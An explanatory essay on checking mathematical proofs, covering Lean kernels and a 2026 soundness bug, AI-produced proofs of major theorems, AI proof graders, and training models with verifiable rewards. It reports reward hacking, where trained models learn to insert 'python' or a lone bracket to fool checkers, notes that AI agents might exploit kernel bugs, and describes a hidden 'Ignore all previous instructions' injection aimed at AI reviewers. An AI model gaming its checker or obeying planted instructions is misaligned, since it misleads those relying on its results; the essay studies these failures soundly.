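But the argument gives no reason to doubt the theorem. The Lean proof reached the final result without the stronger bound, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They also don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether smooth flows can break down can rely on the formal proof and ignore the paper, provided the formal statement is right.

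They also argue, more generally, that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. The meaning of an ambiguous passage can depend on the answer to a computational problem, and they show that such problems can be harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Like Richardson's theorem about zero tests, this result leaves open how often translation succeeds in practice.

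*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes Pistis, a program that translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean and tries to preserve their reasoning. Each translation must meet five conditions. The program has exposed errors in arguments by people and by AI, but it works only for Euclidean geometry and relies on a person or a language model to judge whether a translation is faithful.

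Someone also has to translate the theorem's statement, and may get it wrong. Bastounis and colleagues assume in their examples that this translation is correct. It is much easier to check than the translation of a whole proof, because a statement may take only a few lines.

### Does the code compile?

To compile a Lean project, a computer has to build every proof object and pass it to the kernel. A laptop can do this for an ordinary project, but compiling a very large one can be a serious obstacle.

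In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, because compiling AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

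### Does the code prove that statement?

A proof can compile without proving the intended theorem, even if the last line of the code appears to state it. The author may have added an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or given a familiar name a new meaning. Some tactics also run a calculation outside the kernel and assume that its result is correct.

Lean's Comparator tool addresses these problems. Someone other than the solver writes a short "challenge" file, which states the theorem using only trusted definitions and leaves out the proof. Comparator then tests whether the "solution" proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only the permitted axioms. The person checking the result needs to read only the challenge file.

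### Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians expect this to be true but haven't proved it. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, though it was invalid.

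*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel skipped a check for one complicated kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan used the missing check to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel that many people use to double-check proofs. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had skipped, but the version used had a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design. Checking with several kernels therefore helps most when their authors worked independently and users keep them up to date.

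Some people suggested removing the Lean features that let users send such a definition to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass those features by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs whoever sends them.

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a kernel with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The result was con-leche, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets each type as a set and each proof object as a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

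Relying on con-leche still means trusting that set theory is consistent, that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly, and that the compiler didn't turn correct code into a faulty program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean now comes with all of these kernels, and one command runs them on a project.

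| Checker | What it removes from the trusted base | What still has to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel | Whoever found the proof, and the tactics they used | The kernel's code, Lean's logic, the compiler |
| nanoda as well | Bugs that only one of the two kernels has | Lean's logic, and no pair of bugs that lets the same false proof through |
| con-leche | Programming mistakes in the checker, flaws in Lean's logic | Set theory, the compiler, the official kernel's check of con-leche's own proof |
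| con-ron as well as con-leche | Bugs in Lean's compiler that Rust's compiler doesn't share | Set theory, the proof linking the two versions |

None of these kernels can tell whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

An AI system rewarded for proofs might look for kernel bugs instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try this without being told to. But strong models have become very good at finding such bugs. After the July report, an AI system from OpenAI helped find several more in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

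### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no full proof in prose. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct and met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

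The formal statement was in Mathlib long before the proof. In words, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these conditions one at a time. The statement would be false without the second condition, which excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeta function is zero but the real part is not ½.

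The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one. Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis left out the condition that s is not 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the arbitrary value at 1 were zero, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis itself. The definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives about −0.977, so the condition is unnecessary.

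Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The statements of all five theorems take about twenty lines. Three of them are new with the release, so experts had not studied them for years, as they had the statements in Mathlib.

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that others combined the proof with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. This is further evidence that the main statement is the right one, because a reader can understand the inequality without relying on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and the zeta function. The inequality states that for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ·n·log log n, where γ is about 0.577.

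*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks at MIT. All 175,187 Lean files compiled without errors. The copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, and the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche's statement comparison matched the statements of all five theorems to those in a challenge file that imported only Mathlib.

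An independent audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), tested the statement in another way. It wrote out the hypothesis in full, without Mathlib's name for it, and derived it from Alpöge's theorem. Lean accepted the derivation with the same three axioms.

Nanoda and con-leche then checked the proof from an exported 62-gigabyte file, which contains only proof data and so can't run malicious code. Nanoda accepted it after 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean4lean checked the compiled files instead and at first accepted all but five modules. Those five had reached its step limit, and they passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition.

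Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately on the first day. Its run on the whole exported file was much slower because it uses only one thread. Maier notes that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, after the communities had certified the proof. By then, four other kernels had accepted the file.

Claude played a part in both the proof and the checking. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code to run their checks. This is less of a concern because not everything depends on Claude. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, the files and logs are public, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

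### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this removed at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the proof. Most of the rest developed the mathematics that argument needed, much of which Mathlib didn't yet have.

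On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. If Mathlib is already compiled, the short edition takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked the short edition a day later. All 794 modules compiled, and the axioms were the same three. Comparator confirmed the five statements, and six kernels, including two versions of Lean's own, accepted the proof in a five-hour run. The text of the statements matches the original exactly, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the underlying definitions had changed.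 He has not formally checked that they are equivalent, though Artificial Wasteland found that its own 32 theorems about the statements hold in both versions.

### What checking costs

Finding the proof took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November according to the timeline in Alpöge's note, and certifying it took a day. Most of that day went to compiling the code and organising the checks, since the fastest kernel took only a few minutes.

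Checking the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples took 16,000 processor hours. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about three thousand times smaller, and checking it with nanoda took at most 37 processor hours. The Pythagorean proof is larger and took longer to check because it covers a million cases, while the other proof consists mostly of reusable general theorems.

Writing a formal proof used to be the part that took the most work. Hales recalls that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026).

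The amount of code is growing faster than the tools can handle. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The independent kernels currently have to check a project as a single exported file, which he thinks won't work at that size. His team is developing ways to check only the parts that have changed.

### What acceptance leaves open

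When Maier wrote about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who said he had not mastered large parts of it. He and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

Rubinstein has since written a 265-page guide to the argument with help from several AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. Another project, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. A reader can therefore be sure that the theorem is true while having only a rough idea of why.

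Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he doesn't *know* them until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. This fairly describes most readers, who will never run Lean's kernel. But Lean's check is easier to test than an expert's opinion, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it.

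Avigad and colleagues are more concerned about what happens to the code afterwards. They see little lasting value in 13 million lines that confirm Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians already believed it. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team already working on that theorem found it easier to discard the code and start again than to clean it up.

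They want formal libraries that people can use to generalise theorems, find connections and improve definitions. A kernel doesn't test for any of this, so it accepts clumsy proofs as well as elegant ones. They agree that the formal proof was valuable for Navier–Stokes, where the answer had been unknown, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. But they think a poor formalisation of a theorem that nobody doubted is worse than none.

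## Judging a proof written in ordinary language

Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose. A prose proof leaves out steps that the reader has to supply, so it is not a certificate in the strict sense. The standard proof that √2 is irrational is an example. Suppose √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even, say p = 2r. Substituting gives q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p/q was in lowest terms.

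The same argument also "proves" that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. Suppose √4 = p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 4q², so p is a multiple of 4, say p = 4r. Substituting gives q² = 4r², so q is a multiple of 4 too, and p/q was not in lowest terms. The mistake is inferring that p is a multiple of 4 because p² is, which fails when p = 2. In the proof for √2, the matching step is valid, because odd numbers have odd squares and so p must be even if p² is. Neither text gives a reason for the step, and a reader who doesn't work one out can't tell the good proof from the bad one.

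David Hilbert defined proof in a way that leaves no gaps. As Nesterov recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), a proof under this definition is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, "A" and "A implies B". Lean's kernel checks something similar. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in Hilbert's form.

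### Refereeing

Before a journal publishes a proof, its editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. They consider whether the result is right, new and interesting, and they usually do this unpaid, alongside their own research. They tend to concentrate on the steps where arguments of that kind usually fail, and few check every line of a long paper.

Published proofs sometimes contain errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Sometimes referees can't check a whole proof. A panel of twelve spent about four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and reported being 99% certain of it, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then turned to formal proof.

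It is hard to say how often errors survive refereeing, because we know only about the ones somebody noticed. Tests of AI graders have the same problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests graders on research papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. If a grader flags something else in one of these papers, it may be a false alarm or a second mistake that the author missed, so the test gives only an upper limit on false alarms.

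Experts often disagree about marks even on short proofs. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues made 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in correct ones. Two experts marked them out of seven. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave identical marks to only 32.3% of 65 proofs. Experts agree much more often when they only have to say pass or fail. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% for competition proofs. An AI grader that disagrees with an expert on one pass-or-fail decision in ten may therefore be doing as well as a second expert would.

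### How AI graders compare

In early 2025, the MathArena project had experts mark language models' proofs for that year's USA Olympiad. The best model earned about a quarter of the marks and the others less than 5%, although such models were already doing well in contests that ask only for a number. A model can reach the right number through invalid reasoning and still get full credit when only the answer is marked. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were writing proofs worth a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers also began to publish sets of expert-graded proofs for testing AI graders, such as the Open Proof Corpus, with more than 5,000 proofs, and IMO-GradingBench, with 1,000.

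Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements most. The two experts scored 0.76 with each other, and no model agreed with the experts that well. The researchers then tried a method in which a model writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and rates how fair each case is, spending more time on the marks that look promising or uncertain. This raised kappa by 26.4% over the best previous grader.

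Kappa combines how often a grader accepts wrong proofs with how often it rejects right ones, but someone deciding whether to accept a proof needs to know each rate separately.

There is plenty of evidence that AI judges accept false proofs. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent over a thousand hours grading university-level proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), AI judges gave nearly perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations in that benchmark. The paper also reports a test in which models were asked to prove false theorems, and the best model produced a "proof" about 29% of the time. A model that will argue for a false statement when asked may also accept someone else's argument for one too easily.

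*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from MathArena, describes a similar test that doesn't require grading proofs. Every statement in the test is false, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the AI judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have one. The judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses. That is a good result for this easier task, but it doesn't measure how well the judge can check mathematics.

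Authors can also try to steer an AI grader. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the background. The instruction began "Ignore all previous instructions". The journal published the paper and later retracted it. Lean's kernel can't be steered this way because it doesn't follow instructions written in English.

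False rejections seem to have different causes. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of teaching assistants gave a solution the same quality rating 87% of the time, while an AI grader matched them 67% and 63% of the time. When the assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. The AI grader often found the error but penalized it too heavily. It also required more explicit reasoning and sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

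If a grader scores some proofs too high and others too low, the errors can cancel out in the average. In *GTBench* (2026), an AI grader gave GPT-5's graph theory proofs an average of 82%, and experts gave them 81%. But across the benchmark's proofs, the kappa between that grader and individual experts was only 0.48 to 0.64. Pairs of experts didn't agree much more closely, with values from 0.48 to 0.77.

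*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a grader that checks each deduction on its own and then confirms any flaw it finds. The grader rejected all 10 wrong proofs and accepted 8 of 11 right ones. Simpler graders had repeatedly accepted some of the wrong proofs.

One of the grader's false rejections was caused by an unstated convention. The proof inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, as in [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and zero has no inverse. The expert had accepted the proof because the matrices that arise in that subject normally have positive diagonals. A few words stating this convention would have made the proof acceptable to both the expert and the grader.

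Catching ten wrong proofs out of ten is also weaker evidence of a grader's reliability than it sounds, because a grader that accepts 26% of wrong proofs would still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

### How many accepted proofs are wrong

Suppose that 10% of submitted proofs are wrong, and that a grader accepts 20% of wrong proofs and 95% of right ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones and 855 of the 900 right ones. So 20 of the 875 accepted proofs are wrong, or 2.3%. The same grader does much worse when more of the submissions are wrong:

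| Wrong proofs per 1,000 submitted | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 100 | 475 | 17.4% |
| 900 | 180 | 95 | 65.5% |

A respected journal in a field where authors check their work carefully might be near the top of this table, while a program that makes thousands of attempts at open problems is probably nearer the bottom. In the last row, the grader could accept only 5 of the 900 wrong proofs, or one in 180, to keep wrong proofs to 5% of those accepted. To show with 95% confidence that a grader is that good, it would have to reject every one of about 540 wrong proofs in a test. The step-level test had only ten.

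Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong proof will pass. If a solver submits ten wrong versions of a proof, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

### A sign error and a 940-page draft

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than a day after releasing them in October 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee for either of those two who took the construction as given could have checked every other line without finding the problem.

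OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Together the 17 make up 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only what came to light in the first few days, so it isn't an error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors to find.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), said the company corrects errors when it finds them and withdraws papers it can't repair, and called this an iterative process. This leaves much of the refereeing to readers. A campaign group of professional mathematicians complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

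The other case involves a proof written without AI. On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil (2026), the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version in *Hurried Announcement*. Vakil wrote that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with help from different AI models.

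财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) lists three reported problems with the draft proof: a key calculation that may be wrong, an inference that doesn't hold, and placeholder text where the final theorem and its proof should be. A reader could notice the placeholder text without AI. Masullo said that he had known about many errors and had planned to spend about a year revising the draft, and Conrad said that a major revision was under way. These details don't support the conclusion that AI found in hours what an expert had missed in months.

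In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage gave little weight to the AI reports, even though he had long doubted that Masullo's work would succeed. In his experience, ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. A real error in a draft doesn't show that the approach is hopeless.

The reports were still useful, because a specific objection is much easier to check than a 940-page proof. An expert can go straight to the line that supposedly doesn't follow, but would have to check every line to confirm that the whole proof is right. So AI graders are more trustworthy for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. Checking a mistaken objection wastes an expert's time, but an error in a proof that the grader wrongly accepts can go unnoticed for years.

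### More graders, and separate ones

One remedy is to use several graders and accept a proof only if all of them do. If three graders each accept 20% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.8% of wrong proofs, but also only 86% of right ones. If 900 of every 1,000 proofs are wrong, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong falls from 65.5% with one grader to about 8% with three.

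But the graders' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose one wrong proof in ten contains a flaw that none of the graders can see, and their other mistakes are independent. Each grader still accepts 20% of wrong proofs overall, but more than half of the proofs that all three accept are now wrong. Adding more graders of the same kind barely helps.

Graders are most likely to make the same mistakes when they are copies of one model, or when they all work from the same marking scheme and reference solution. Different models can also make the same mistakes, since companies train them on much of the same text. On multiple-choice tests, models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and stronger models do so more often. In the step-level study, all three of the simpler graders repeatedly accepted the same wrong proof. A check that works differently, such as a numerical test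 or a search for counterexamples, is more valuable than another grader of the same kind because it doesn't depend on whether the prose is convincing.

A grader who checks a proof step by step is less likely to miss a gap because the writing is fluent. The check needs to cover the claims the proof takes from other sources as well as its deductions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false claim, every later step can be locally valid, with no visible sign of error. Even if each step is correct, the steps together may not prove the theorem, for instance because they leave out a case.

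*ALBILICH* (Gong, Zeng and Yang, 2026) addresses both problems with a system of AI agents in which the agents that write a proof cannot approve it. A "strict verifier" checks each claim, including its assumptions and any theorem it cites, and records whatever is missing as a debt. An "integration verifier" then checks that the approved claims together prove the original statement. If a claim later loses its approval, so does any proof that depends on it. The system solved all ten problems in one benchmark, and human experts confirmed its solutions to two problems in group theory. These results show that the system can produce correct proofs, but not how many wrong ones its verifiers would accept.

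The verifier also doesn't rerun the computer algebra calculations that some claims rest on. It only reads the code and the output. Rerunning a calculation would be easy and would catch a corrupted or misreported result.

Using separate agents to write and certify a proof keeps an agent from approving its own work, and a certifier that starts fresh isn't influenced by the writer's earlier attempts. But if both agents use the same model, they may make the same mistake. Translating the proof into Lean avoids this problem, although the translation can establish the theorem without establishing that the written argument is correct, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

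## Training models on answers that can be checked

AI companies also use checkers to train the learned models whose answers people then have to judge. The main method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, which became popular in 2025 through R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, choosing its words partly at random.
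2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a common version of step 3 that subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers score 1.73 and the others score −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight answers, or none, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

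Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks where a program can check the result by comparing a short answer with an answer key, running code on test cases, or verifying a formal proof. Comparing final answers is useless for a proof in prose, because every attempt to prove a theorem, valid or not, ends with the same conclusion.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out both threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the first calculation full reward, so training makes crossing out digits more likely. Problems like 13/39 discourage this mistake, but a bad method can survive if it works on most of the training problems.

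Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept other people's incorrect proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in logic problems that required models to find a rule explaining labelled examples. The checker tested only the labels, so models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard problems.

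*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies decisions governed by rules that a program can execute. The program can determine exactly which of a model's stated reasons affect the decision and reward the model for giving relevant ones. Checkers that test only results can't do this for mathematics or code.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each answer the checker accepts, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a gap of 0.7 instead of the 1 a perfect checker would give. If the checker's mistakes are random, the model should still learn, but more slowly. It should learn nothing if right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and it should learn to give wrong answers if those earn more.

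Experiments partly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of the questions were reversed, although it should only have learned more slowly.

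A checker's mistakes do far more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". A model trained with it solved 0.6% of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

The comparison in step 3 explains how a rare mistake can become common. For example, a model might solve 30% of its problems and write "python" in one answer in a hundred. Those answers always earn 1, while the others earn 0.3 on average, so training makes "python" more likely. Once almost every answer contains the word, almost every reward is 1 and the scores are close to zero, so training no longer moves the model back towards right answers. AlphaEvolve's searches also exploited loose evaluators, but that affected only the objects they found, whereas here the model itself gets worse.

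A low error rate measured before training is weak evidence that a checker is safe to train with. The rate measures how often the checker fails on the answers the model gives before training, and training changes those answers.

### Rules and language models as checkers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the two usual kinds of answer checker. A rule-based checker uses hand-written rules to decide whether an answer matches the key, and a model-based checker asks a language model to decide. They used GPT-4o to determine which of 8,000 answers were right, and its judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000.

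When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But these checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of problems. For example, they can reject "3 hours" when the answer key has "180 minutes". They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Huang and colleagues then trained a model with a combined checker, which used a small language model to recheck any answer the rules rejected. The model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training took about 26% longer.

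Next they trained the small language model to check answers. It became more accurate on the fixed set of answers but worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of using it to train another model, rewards rose sharply while the true success rate fell, and training eventually collapsed. The model being trained had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted.

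The original small model also had this weakness. In a separate test, it accepted nearly meaningless answers, such as a lone bracket, 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the specially trained checker. Yet nothing went wrong when Huang and colleagues used the original model as the checker in training. They suggest that the model being trained was too weak to learn to exploit it, but the same model did learn to exploit the specially trained checker. One successful training run therefore doesn't show that a checker is robust. A third type of checker, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of these answers and remained reliable throughout training.

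Gupta and Joshi give error rates for both kinds of checker on a standard set of 500 problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One model-based checker, however, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. And one rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which matters when a question asks for an exact count.

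Rejecting a correct answer is usually less dangerous than accepting a wrong one, but it also affects what a model learns. One model began answering in Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers written in English.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. This matters because random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards helped other model families little or made them worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. A higher score on that test is therefore not enough to show that the rewards taught the model any mathematics.

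### AlphaProof and rewards from Lean

Lean's kernel avoids most of these mistakes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used the kernel to train AlphaProof. A neural network suggests tactics and a search program tries them in Lean. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so training favors short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty.

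AlphaProof needed far more formal statements than people had written. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong: on 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's statement was correct 60% of the time. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero is false, but AlphaProof can still train by disproving it.

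A mistranslation matters much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts therefore wrote the Lean statements by hand. Some problems required finding an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property. A Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems by training on variants of each for two to three days. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together they earned a silver-medal score.

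AlphaProof's search uses private axioms as placeholders for goals it hasn't yet proved. Hubert and colleagues therefore ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a graded grader

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in prose, so its rewards come from a learned grader. Shao and colleagues had experts mark a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained the grader to predict the marks. But the grader could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing a flaw that didn't exist. So they trained a second grader to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the first grader's reward for predicting the mark by the second grader's score. The average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second grader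 also measured this improvement.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect receives 0, a worthless proof whose flaws it describes accurately receives 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, but only if the grader detects the mistake. If the grader misses it, a wrong proof can still receive the full reward.

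As the proofs got harder, the researchers replaced expert marking by having the graders check each proof many times. They used no human marks for new proofs in the last two rounds of training. In spot checks, the graders' marks agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts marked the final contest results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

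The proofs the system got completely right had also passed all 64 of its own checks. This is encouraging, but the model that wrote the proofs also ran every check, so the checks could all miss the same error. Unlike Lean, the grader has no proven limit on how often it accepts a false proof.

### Prover–verifier games

A checker can only help if it can follow the solution. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), one model, the prover, is trained to get another, the verifier, to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems.

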